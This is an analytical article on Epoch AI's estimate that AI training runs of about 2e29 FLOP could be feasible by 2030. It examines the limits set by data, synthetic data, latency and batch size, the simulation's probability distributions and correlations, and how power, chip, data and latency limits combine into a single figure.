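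| Increase in compute | Avoidable error left if model and data both grow | Avoidable error left if only the model grows | Increase with both growing that gives the same result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 times | 84% | 85% | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 67% | 72% | 6.4 times |
| 100 times | 45% | 60% | 19 times |

The on-trend run of 2e29 FLOP is 2.7 times the limit of 7.5e28 FLOP for today's web text. If a developer reached that size by enlarging only the model, the result would match that of a run of about 1.8e29 FLOP with enough data, so the data shortage would waste about 8% of the compute. The waste grows quickly for larger runs, and even an infinitely large model would have half the avoidable error. In a note, Epoch AI considers undertraining by a factor of up to 3,000 and estimates that, at that point, extra compute would improve the model a tenth as fast as under Chinchilla scaling.

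Undertraining could reduce performance more than the formula suggests, because the formula measures only how well a model predicts text. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* found that performance on reasoning tasks peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter and declined at lower ratios. The undertrained run of 2e29 FLOP would have only 7.5 tokens per parameter.

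The formula also assumes that the model sees new text throughout training, but the 500 trillion tokens include five passes over the same material. One reader of Nesov's essay suspected that very large datasets could usefully be repeated fewer times than the small ones used in experiments, because they already contain the same ideas in many forms. Nesov replied that repeating good data can still be better than adding bad data. In a 2023 experiment, two passes over the better half of a dataset worked better than one pass over all of it.

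More recently, researchers have studied what developers can do with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that standard training methods overfit after too many passes over the data. The model learns its training text too closely and gets worse at predicting new text. Stronger regularization, which discourages overfitting, corrects the problem. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a choice between more passes, a larger model and different regularization.

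Another option is ensembling, in which a developer trains several models and combines their predictions. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that with ensembling, error kept falling as compute increased. But it illustrates the gains on a dataset of 100 million tokens, a millionth of the 100 trillion good tokens on the web. Also, training several models separately is not quite the same as a single training run.

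Unlike a shortage of power or chips, a shortage of data would therefore not prevent a larger run. If the data were enough for only 6e28 FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, a developer with sufficient chips and power could still complete a run of 2e29 FLOP. By the formula above, that run would waste about 12% of its compute.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is data produced by AI models. Epoch AI thought it would probably help overcome a shortage, but excluded it from the estimate because the evidence was mixed. One reason it might help is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can keep only those that pass tests.

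To estimate the cost, Epoch AI imagined using a model with *N* parameters to generate data for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model would have √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters:

Training on one token: 6 × 3.2*N* ≈ 19*N* FLOP

Generating one token: 10 × 2*N* = 20*N* FLOP

The second line includes a factor of ten because the older model has to reason step by step to produce text good enough for the new one. Generating the data takes about as much compute as training on it, so a run that used only synthetic data would need twice the compute. A developer with enough chips and power for 2e29 FLOP would have about 1e29 left for the training itself.

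To generate data for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the model. Generating useful text is harder because there is often no simple test of its quality. A model that learns too much from AI-written text may stagnate or get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Epoch AI also noted that using more compute on each output usually stops improving quality after a 10- to 100-fold increase.

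Since then, developers have used synthetic data in pre-training on a much larger scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, which prepared the data for this model and two smaller ones, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The synthetic total is about 1% of the 820 trillion tokens a dense model would need for a run of 2e29 FLOP.

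*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared ways of rephrasing web text by training a model on 21 billion tokens for each one, then used the best method to make a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Because rephrasing starts from existing text, it may be more like a better form of repetition than a new source of information.

Reinforcement learning depends much less on human text. When it is used to train reasoning models, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human data and led to trillions of generated tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, and simulated environments and models that judge the answers can require additional compute.

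In 2025 Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning could replace text. He cited a study in which models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had only a few tries. With enough tries, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the original models did better. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable and might not create new ones. He noted that most reasoning models at the time were first attempts, and expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

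Later that year, Epoch AI reported that reasoning models did improve with more reinforcement learning compute. It concluded that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data in general would not, if either synthetic data or images and video proved useful enough. It expected difficult problems with easily checked answers to become especially valuable, because developers can use each one to generate many more tokens of training data. Software engineering tasks with tests are one example.

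## The limit set by delays inside the training cluster

Some steps of training have to happen one after another, so a training run would take time even with unlimited chips, power and data. Epoch AI calls the resulting limit on training compute the latency wall and puts it at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse. The chips can process all the tokens in a batch at once, but they have to update the model before they start the next batch. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic in each step but doesn't shorten the small fixed delays in starting a calculation and passing on the result.

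### From microseconds to a run size

The delays set a minimum length for the run:

training time ≥ delay per layer × layers × (tokens ÷ batch size)

The term in brackets is the number of batches. For the delay per layer, Epoch AI started with a server of eight chips joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range connection. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (µs), and combining the results from several chips takes another 9.2. A layer has four multiplications in sequence, and each batch passes through it twice:

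2 × 4 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 µs

Epoch AI used 120 µs in its worked example, along with batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored figure for GPT-4. It took the number of layers from a pattern in the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained:

layers = 0.088 × parameters^0.27

This gives about 120 layers for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and 6.5 times as many for one a thousand times larger. With 20 tokens per parameter, the inequality becomes

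parameters^1.27 ≤ (time × batch size) ÷ (20 × 0.088 × delay per layer)

Nine months is about 24 million seconds, so the largest possible model has roughly 700 trillion parameters. Training it would take 120 × (700 trillion)², or about 6e31 FLOP. The model would have about 900 layers, and the run would process about 230 million batches at a tenth of a second each.

A cluster that large would have to split each multiplication among many servers, and connections between servers are slower than those within a server. In Epoch AI's example, 300 million H100s work in groups of 2,000, and each exchange of results involves 16 servers. Every doubling of the number of servers in an exchange adds 10 µs, so one multiplication takes about 50 µs and one layer takes about 400 µs. Putting 400 µs into the formula gives 8e30 FLOP. Because the delay and the cluster size affect each other, Epoch AI solved for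 both together and got 7e30 FLOP.

Larger models can probably use larger batches, which would raise the limit again. Epoch AI adopted the conjecture in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) that the useful batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI wrote that this would raise the limit by a factor of ten, but its range changed little, from 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP with fixed batches to 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP with growing batches. The second range became its final estimate.

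The initial batch size may explain this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph start from GPT-3's 4 million tokens, and their rule gives about 70 million at 7e30 FLOP, little more than the fixed 60 million. If they had started from GPT-4's rumored 60 million, the same rule would give about 500 million.

These delays matter little for a run of 2e29 FLOP. The run would train a model with about 420 layers on 14 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Even at 400 µs per layer, the delays would add up to only 26 days. The limit is lower for shorter runs. At 400 µs per layer, the largest run possible in two months is about 7.5e29 FLOP, which is still nearly four times the on-trend size of 2e29 FLOP.

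Engineers could also reduce the delays. Connecting servers directly to one another in a mesh would keep delays from growing with the number of servers, but the wiring would be more complicated. Larger servers would help too. Meta rewrote Nvidia's communication software to train Llama 3.1 and reported saving tens of microseconds per exchange. However, Epoch AI suspected that exchanges of medium-sized results take longer than the published figures it used, which would make its estimate too high.

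The assumption about the number of layers has less support than the assumption about the delay. The formula for layers describes the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and they did not test whether those models had the best depth. If developers could keep models at 120 layers and make them wider, the limit at 400 µs would rise from 8e30 to about 2.6e32 FLOP. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but this doesn't establish that a model would perform as well if it were trained with fewer layers from the start.

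### How large a batch can usefully be

After each batch, the chips average the parameter changes calculated from its tokens. A larger batch gives a more precise average, so each update can be larger and training needs fewer of them. Around the critical batch size, the average becomes precise enough that extra tokens add computation without greatly reducing the number of updates.

OpenAI researchers proposed a formula for the trade-off in 2018. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that it fits language models well except at very small batches:

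tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times larger would cut the steps by only 45% while using more than five times as many tokens.

The cube-root rule comes from an argument about information. The closer a model's predictions are to the real distribution of text, the more samples it takes to detect the remaining errors, so the critical batch size should rise as the avoidable error falls. That error is proportional to about the inverse cube root of model size under the Chinchilla formula. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little direct evidence when they wrote, and they called the growth of critical batch sizes a crucial question that researchers had neglected.

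A few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work came out, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) published an answer in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and defined the critical size more strictly, as the batch at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling predicts. When model and data grew together, the critical size grew with the 0.47th power of the parameter count. When they held the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent dropped to 0.087. The critical size therefore depended on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model.

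Bergsma and colleagues confirmed this with hundreds of models, including many trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also studied the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. This is smaller than the critical batch size, so it is a conservative estimate of the batch size a developer short of time could use.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and compares the result with earlier rules for the optimal batch size by Bergsma and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and DeepSeek. The table extends these rules to the 820 trillion tokens of a 2e29 FLOP run. The last column gives the time lost to delays at 400 µs per layer.

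| Rule | Type of batch size | Exponent on data | Batch for 820 trillion tokens | Delays in a 2e29 run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | 0.38 | 32 million* | 49 days |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Critical | 0.33 | 39 million | 40 days |
| Epoch AI's example | Assumed | None | 60 million | 26 days |
| Schaipp | Optimal | 0.57 | 180 million | 9 days |
| Li and colleagues | Optimal | 0.57 | 190 million | 8 days |
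| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | 0.47 | 180 to 230 million | 7 to 9 days |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | 0.69 | 1.6 billion | 1 day |

*With sequences of 2,048 tokens.

The batch sizes in the table span a factor of fifty, which isn't surprising when the rules are extrapolated so far. To isolate the effect of data, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on at most roughly 24 billion tokens, about 1/34,000 of what the 2e29 run would need. Still, even with the smallest batch in the table, the delays total less than two months. Most of the rules give batches larger than the 60 million tokens Epoch AI assumes, so its assumption looks cautious for a run of this size.

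Developers can also change the batch size during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly at different points in training and found a similar trend for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then retrained a 1-billion-parameter model, starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, and reached a slightly lower error than the original with 43% fewer steps.

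A different optimizer, the procedure that uses the averaged changes to update the model, may allow even larger batches. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and SOAP account for how the parameters in a whole matrix relate to one another. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought methods of this general kind could greatly increase the critical batch size, but doubted they would ever be practical for frontier runs.

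Evidence published since then favors these optimizers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a 2026 Nvidia study, Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on subsets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Models trained with Muon and SOAP still learned efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while results with AdamW got worse. Zhang and colleagues' rule, derived using an AdamW-type optimizer, would put the critical batch size for 3 trillion tokens at no more than 17 million tokens.

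The models' design may explain part of their tolerance for large batches. The largest ones Khona and colleagues tested were mixture-of-experts models, in which each expert processes only a small part of the batch. If the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, an expert receives about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through are still trained on all 100 million.

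Smaller studies had mixed results on whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW as batches grow. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that the extra data AdamW needed did not shrink with larger batches in a 1-billion-parameter model. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), the gap narrowed at the largest batches in a 320-million-parameter model. The Nvidia result deserves more weight because its models and batches were much closer to frontier scale, but a batch of 100 million tokens is still well short of the 1.1 billion that Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 design for a training network of 23 data centers.

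### When chips start to wait for data

A cluster becomes inefficient long before it reaches the latency wall. Suppose a developer increases the compute of a training run 100-fold without making it longer. The cluster needs 100 times as many chips, but the model is only ten times larger, so with the same batch size each batch requires only ten times as much arithmetic. Each chip therefore does a tenth as much work per batch as before.

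Small pieces are a problem because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one number (one byte) from its memory. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes *d*³ operations and moves about 3*d*² numbers, or *d*/3 operations per number. With fewer than about 900 rows, the chip spends time waiting for its memory. The network between chips is slower than the memory and causes a similar problem.

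Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find where this begins to matter. They simplified the model to a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each, since such multiplications make up most of the work. A developer can divide that work in four ways:

- by data, with different chips processing different parts of the batch;
- by layer, with each group of chips passing its output to the next;
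- within a layer, with several chips sharing one multiplication;
- by expert, in mixture-of-experts models.

For each run size, the simulator searched the possible combinations for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. It assumed 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI's pattern for depth, and batches that grow from 4 million tokens by the cube-root rule. It also assumed that chips never fail, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

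With H100s in servers of eight, utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once training runs reached about 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 for sparse ones. For dense models on the older A100, the threshold was 3e28. The H100 server calculates about three times as fast as the A100 server, but its memory and network are only about twice as fast, so data movement starts to limit it at a smaller training run.

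Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the latency wall at about 2e31 FLOP. It works through a simple case with a delay of 9 µs per multiplication, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, which allows a model of 400 trillion parameters. The 2e31 figure is within a factor of three of the 7e30 FLOP in the 2030 estimate, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the 2030 estimate assumes much longer delays and many more layers, and its larger batches and longer run make up for most of the difference.

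Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that such figures could be off by a factor of 10 or 100, because the largest run depends on the square of nearly every input. Past 2e28 FLOP, a developer can still do a larger run by adding chips, though each chip does less, until the run reaches the wall, where adding chips no longer helps.

### What this means for a run of 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI left the efficiency problem out of its 2030 estimate. In a note, it said it expected the imbalance between calculation and memory access to constrain current hardware more than delays do, but that it was unclear how this would change. It acknowledged in an appendix that utilization falls as clusters grow.

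The omission has little effect on the latency range. It matters more for power and chips, the two limits Epoch AI expected training runs to reach first, because both calculations use 40% utilization regardless of the run's size. At 20% utilization, the same power and chips would support a run half as large.

How much utilization would fall depends on the length of the run. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the threshold grows with the square of the training time, because a longer run needs fewer chips and gives each of them a bigger piece of the work. They suggest that past the threshold, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Applying this to dense models on H100s gives a rough idea of the cost:

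| Length of the run | Efficiency threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed for 2e29, compared with constant utilization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 9e27 | 2.8 to 4.7 times |
| 3 months | 2e28 | 2.2 to 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.1e29 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

Epoch AI's figure of 6 GW for the on-trend run assumes about seven months of training. With 1.2 to 1.4 times as many chips, the run would need 7 to 8 GW, nearly all of the 8 GW that Epoch AI expected one company to have. The effect would be much larger for a two-month run, which already needs the most power.

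These numbers describe H100s, though, and a run in 2030 will use later chips. Connecting more chips at NVLink speed helps because less data has to cross the slower network between servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements for dense models:

| Hardware | Efficiency threshold (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 |
| The same, with all delays cut tenfold | 1e29 |
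| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4e29 |
| Both improvements | 5e31 |

A fast enough network would make a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP efficient even if delays were no shorter. The simpler formula gives a more optimistic result for a SuperPOD, which extends NVLink beyond a single server. It suggests that bandwidth would no longer be the constraint, and that training would stay efficient up to about 3e30 FLOP, where delays would begin to reduce efficiency.

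Nvidia has since moved partway in this direction with its GB200 NVL72 system, which links 72 chips instead of eight. In the simpler formula, a group nine times larger raises the threshold 81-fold if nothing else changes. But each chip is also about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, while its connection to the network outside the group is typically no faster, which lowers the threshold about sixfold. Together, these changes raise the threshold a little over tenfold, from 2e28 to roughly 2e29 FLOP for a three-month run. This estimate is calculated from specifications, has all the uncertainty of the original formula, and is no substitute for running the full simulator on the newer hardware.

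Larger batches would raise the threshold even further, because they give each chip more work per batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline rule allows only about 27 million tokens per batch at the threshold of 2e28 FLOP. When Epoch AI replaced that rule with the one from Zhang and colleagues, the threshold for H100s rose to about 3e30, 15 times the on-trend run. With DeepSeek's rule it rose to 3e33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered rather optimistic.

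The batch-size research of 2025 and 2026 therefore makes the omission less serious than it looked in 2024. Batches of 100 million tokens already work on models of 72 billion parameters, and a 2e29 FLOP run would use far more data, so it could probably tolerate larger batches. A big loss of efficiency at that scale now seems likely only if critical batch sizes stop growing soon after the scales tested so far, or if developers insist on very short runs.

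## The probability distributions behind the ranges

Epoch AI describes the simulation behind its 80% intervals in Appendix A of the 2024 report. For each uncertain input, such as the growth of chip production or the length of a run, it estimated the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It thought the true value had a 10% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 90% chance of being below the third. Epoch AI based these estimates on evidence where it could find any, along with its own "guesses and intuitions."

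The simulation draws a value for every input, calculates the largest run that each limit would allow, and repeats this many times. With 10,000 repetitions, for example, the 80% interval would run from about the 1,000th smallest result to the 9,000th.

A few rules prevent implausible draws. For example, data centers for non-AI uses can't grow faster than data centers as a whole. If a draw has 10% growth overall and 11% in non-AI uses, the rule lowers the 11% to 10%, which raises the American power left for AI in 2030 from about 2 GW to about 5 GW.

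### From three guesses to a curve

To draw values, the simulation needs a complete probability distribution that agrees with the three guesses. A normal distribution has only two adjustable numbers, its mean and its spread, so it usually can't match all three. Epoch AI used metalog distributions, a flexible family that Keelin introduced in *The Metalog Distributions* (2016). *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, replaced the gamma distribution with metalogs for the same reason when fitting respondents' forecasts.

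A metalog is a formula that turns a probability *y* into the value that the input has a probability *y* of falling below. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019), in *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, write out a version with nine terms. The first three are enough for three guesses:

*M*(*y*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂ ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) + *a*₃ (*y* − 0.5) ln(*y*/(1 − *y*))

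The first coefficient sets the middle of the distribution, the second its spread and the third how lopsided it is. At *y* = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so *a*₁ is simply the middle guess. At 0.1 and 0.9 the logarithm is −2.197 and 2.197, which gives two more equations:

low guess = *a*₁ − 2.197*a*₂ + 0.879*a*₃

high guess = *a*₁ + 2.197*a*₂ + 0.879*a*₃

Subtracting the first from the second leaves only *a*₂, and adding them gives *a*₃:

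*a*₂ = (high − low) / 4.394

*a*₃ = (high + low − 2 × middle) / 1.758

Three guesses therefore determine the curve. Epoch AI guessed 20%, 33% and 50% for Google's share of the world's AI chips, so the coefficients are 33, 6.8 and 2.3. The curve gives an even chance that the share is between 26% and 41%.

It also gives the share about a 0.3% chance of being negative. Epoch AI prevented this by keeping percentages between 0% and 100%. It also kept yearly growth factors above 1, so that nothing shrinks. The appendix doesn't explain how. Keelin defined versions of the metalog with one or two bounds, which apply the same formula to a logarithm of the distance from the bound.

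The basic version doesn't work for some inputs. The formula must rise steadily with *y*, which with these three percentiles requires the middle guess to be at least a sixth of the way in from either end of the range. Epoch AI's guesses for the number of text tokens that an image is worth were 2, 22 and 290, and 22 is only 7% of the way from 2 to 290, though it is almost exactly in the middle on a logarithmic scale. For this input, the simulation presumably used either a version with a lower bound or a curve that misses one of the guesses. The 2025 survey switched to a different distribution when the basic version failed.

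The guesses do little to constrain the probability of values outside them. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, warn that unbounded curves of this type do not control how likely extreme values are beyond the outermost percentile. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) illustrates the problem with several distributions that have the same median and quartiles. The 99th percentile is 2.3 for one of them, the normal, and 21 for another, the Cauchy.

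This matters less for an 80% interval than for a wider one, because the ends of an 80% interval mostly come from fairly ordinary combinations of inputs. But growth rates compound. If the guesses for yearly growth in chip output are 30%, 60% and 100%, the 99th percentile is 146% with the basic metalog and 167% with the version that keeps growth positive, and after six years output differs by a factor of 1.6.

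### How the inputs move together

Epoch AI used a Gaussian copula to correlate some of the inputs without changing their individual distributions. Drawing every input independently would have ignored connections between them. For example, if companies build data centers quickly, they probably also build bigger ones.

Suppose chip output and run length have a correlation of +0.5. For run length, take guesses of 2, 4.2 and 9 months. (The middle values in this example are the geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.) One draw then works as follows:

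1. Draw two correlated values from a normal distribution. The first is 1.0. The second is 0.52 times the first plus 0.86 times an independent draw, which here is 0.2, for a total of 0.69.
2. Turn both into percentiles. On a normal distribution, 1.0 is the 84th percentile and 0.69 is the 75th.
3. Read each input off its own metalog at that percentile. Chip output grows 90% a year and the run lasts 6.4 months.

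With a correlation of −0.5, the same random numbers would put run length at the 36th percentile, or 3.4 months. (The multiplier is 0.52 because Epoch AI specified Spearman correlations, which compare the ranks of values, and these are slightly smaller than the correlations of the underlying normal values.)

A correlation of +0.5 is fairly strong. If one input is in its top tenth, the other has about a 33% chance of also being in its top tenth, compared with 10% if the two are independent and less than 1% if the correlation is −0.5. The choice of copula is also an assumption because, as Perepolkin and colleagues point out, infinitely many joint distributions are compatible with the same individual distributions.

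Epoch AI specified nine correlations:

| Inputs | Correlation | Epoch AI's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of US data center power and growth of GPU production | +0.5 | Large investments in GPUs would come with investments in power |
| Growth of US data center power and power of the largest campus | +0.5 | Large new campuses suggest that total demand is growing faster |
| Growth of US data center power and bandwidth between data centers | +0.3 | Large efforts to expand power would probably extend to bandwidth |
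| Run length and growth of US data center power | +0.5 | If power is a large constraint, developers will want to train for longer |
| Run length and growth of GPU production | +0.5 | If chip production is a large constraint, developers will want to train for longer |
| Run length and growth of GPU efficiency | −0.7 | If chips improve slowly, runs could get longer |
| Text, image and video data (three pairs) | +0.7 | If one kind of data is plentiful, the others probably are too |

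The correlations between kinds of data widen the data range, because a draw with little text will usually have little video to make up for it. The correlation between power growth and GPU production makes the power and chip limits more likely to be tight in the same draw, but it does not widen the range of either limit, since each input affects a different one.

### Two signs that contradict their reasons

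The table gives run length a correlation of +0.5 with growth in both power and chip supply, the opposite sign from the one the reasons for these correlations imply. Power and chips are scarce when their supply grows slowly, so if scarcity leads developers to train for longer, slow growth should go with long runs, which is a negative correlation. The −0.7 between run length and GPU efficiency has the right sign, since slow improvement goes with long runs.

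Defining the inputs differently wouldn't explain this. If "growth" of data center power meant scarcity, its positive correlations with campus size and bandwidth would be wrong instead. One could defend a positive correlation on grounds other than Epoch AI's. For instance, an industry determined enough to build chips and power stations quickly might also tolerate longer runs.

The power and chip limits are each a supply multiplied by a run length, so the width of their ranges depends on whether those two inputs are positively or negatively correlated. The ranges are wider when the inputs tend to be high together and low together than when one tends to be high while the other is low, because opposite movements partly cancel.

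The chip limit provides an example. Epoch AI's range for the chips available to one run is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, a 20-fold range, and its range for run length is 4.5-fold. If both inputs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the width *W* of the product's 80% interval, its top divided by its bottom, satisfies

(ln *W*)² = (ln 20)² + (ln 4.5)² + 2*r* × ln 20 × ln 4.5

where *r* is the correlation between them. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, this gives:

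| Correlation | Largest run (FLOP) | Top divided by bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 8e28 to 8e30 | 90 |
| +0.5 | 1.1e29 to 5.8e30 | 53 |
| 0 | 1.5e29 to 4.3e30 | 29 |
| −0.5 | 2.2e29 to 2.9e30 | 13 |

The range in the first row runs from the product of the two low guesses to the product of the two high ones. A simulation gives a narrower range unless the inputs always rise and fall together.

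The published range for chips, 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, is 50-fold. Because it is rounded to one digit, it could fit either a zero or a positive correlation. A correlation of −0.5 is much harder to reconcile with it, because the remaining inputs, mainly utilization, would have to vary nearly 20-fold to produce a range that wide. The −0.7 correlation between run length and GPU efficiency also lowers the overall correlation. So the simulation probably did use +0.5, and the sign is probably not just a misprint in the table. This evidence is circumstantial, but the code and the sheet of default parameters, which Epoch AI links from its report, would settle the question.

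If Epoch AI's reasons are right but the signs are wrong, its ranges for power and chips are too wide, though their midpoints should hardly change. In the example, switching from +0.5 to −0.5 raises the bottom of the chip range from about half the on-trend size of 2e29 FLOP to slightly above 2e29. Chips would then look like a less serious obstacle. The outlook for power would change less, because the middle of the power range is about 2e29, and narrowing the range would still leave roughly even odds of reaching that size.

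### What an 80% interval means here

Epoch AI calls its ranges 80% confidence intervals. They express how confident the authors were, after a simulation combined their judgments about each input according to fixed rules. In statistics, the term usually describes a method that would capture the true value in 80% of repeated samples, but these intervals were not calculated from a sample of data. Combining separate judgments has an advantage over guessing the final answer directly, because readers can dispute one input at a time and see how the result changes.

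The simulation treats the guesses as exact, so the intervals are only as good as those guesses. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* considers the case where an expert's stated percentile is off by 2.5 points. If Epoch was modestly overconfident, and its 10th and 90th percentiles were really the 12.5th and 87.5th for every input, the 50-fold range for chips should be about 78-fold.

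Every draw uses the same equations, so the intervals do not account for errors in those equations, which could distort the results more than wrong guesses about the inputs. For example, if larger models did not need more layers, the latency limit could be above the top of its 80% interval. Every draw for power also assumes that other data centers have priority over AI.

One way to deal with this is to run the model under several sets of assumptions. In a separate projection of how many AI models will exceed 1e26 FLOP, Epoch AI presented conservative and aggressive scenarios alongside its median one. The 80% intervals in that projection cover only the inputs that do not vary between scenarios, such as run length and hardware price-performance. The 2024 report has a few such comparisons, including the case in which TSMC makes only AI chips, but its main ranges do not include them.

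Epoch AI also describes its supply estimates as conservative, which is hard to reconcile with its 80% intervals. An 80% interval implies a 10% chance of exceeding the top of the range, but that chance should be higher if the estimate deliberately leans low. For power, the chance of exceeding 45 GW may be well above 10%.

Nobody will be able to check the final intervals directly, because a completed run shows only that its own size was feasible, not how much larger it could have been. The inputs are easier to check, and so far data center power and chip production have both grown at rates in the upper half of the guessed ranges. But a year or two of data on two inputs is too little to show whether the authors guessed low in general.

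## How four limits became one number

A training run needs power, chips, data and time, so the scarcest sets its maximum size. Epoch AI wrote that its four limits, "when considered together," imply that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI explains in its appendix and notes how it combined several calculations into the power limit, but not how it got from the four limits to a single number. The choice of method can change that number by about a factor of two.

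### Three calculations for power

For power, Epoch AI worked out the largest run that many sites could power together, the largest that the links between those sites could support, and the largest that a single campus could power. It then combined the three results in two steps:

1. Take the lower of multi-site power and links, because a run spread over many sites needs both.
2. Take the higher of that result and the single-site run, because a developer can choose whichever arrangement allows more.

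Epoch AI's published range for multi-site power is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, and it stays the same after allowing for the links between sites and adding the single-site option. The links are seldom the limit because their own range starts at 3e29 FLOP. The single-site option adds little because both arrangements depend on how long the run lasts and how efficient the chips are, so a simulation draw that gives a low value for one usually gives a low value for the other. If the two had been unrelated, choosing the higher would have raised the bottom of the range to about 5e28 FLOP.

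The second step can produce a campus too large for the national supply. In a draw with slow growth, the whole country may have only about 5 GW for AI in 2030. If the same draw includes a 5 GW campus, one training run uses all of that power instead of the usual quarter or so. Appendix A doesn't mention a check for this. The positive correlation between campus size and total growth makes such draws less common.

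The smallest of the four limits then sets the size of the largest feasible training run. The table shows every step for three invented draws, all using values within Epoch AI's ranges.

| Largest run (FLOP) | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Middle value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-site power | 2e29 | 1.5e30 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| Links between sites | 2e30 | 8e29 | 1e30 | 1e30 |
| Lower of the two | 2e29 | 8e29 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
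| Single site | 6e28 | 1e29 | 8e28 | 8e28 |
| **Power limit** | 2e29 | 8e29 | 8e28 | 2e29 |
| **Chip limit** | 9e29 | 1.2e30 | 3e29 | 9e29 |
| **Data limit** | 1.6e30 | 1e29 | 5e30 | 1.6e30 |
| **Latency limit** | 2e31 | 1e31 | 3e31 | 2e31 |
| **Smallest of the four limits** | 2e29 | 1e29 | 8e28 | 1e29 |

### The central values

Epoch AI's main figure shows a central value for each limit. SingularityHub, a technology news site, listed these values in September 2024 as multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 2e25 FLOP.

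| Limit | Multiple of GPT-4 | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with the on-trend 2e29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 10,000 | 2e29 | 1 times |
| Chips | 50,000 | 1e30 | 5 times |
| Data | 80,000 | 1.6e30 | 8 times |
| Latency | 1,000,000 | 2e31 | 100 times |

The chip value is rounded from the 9e29 FLOP in Epoch AI's text, which is 45,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review by independent experts, gives a higher chip limit of 100,000 times. It also expresses less confidence that delays are a distant problem, citing estimates that include the difficulty of moving data between chips, which Epoch AI left out of its four limits. These estimates put the point at which training runs become impossible somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4.

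Power has the lowest central value, which equals both Epoch AI's overall result and the on-trend size. Under the median power forecast, there would therefore be just enough electricity to continue the trend until 2030.

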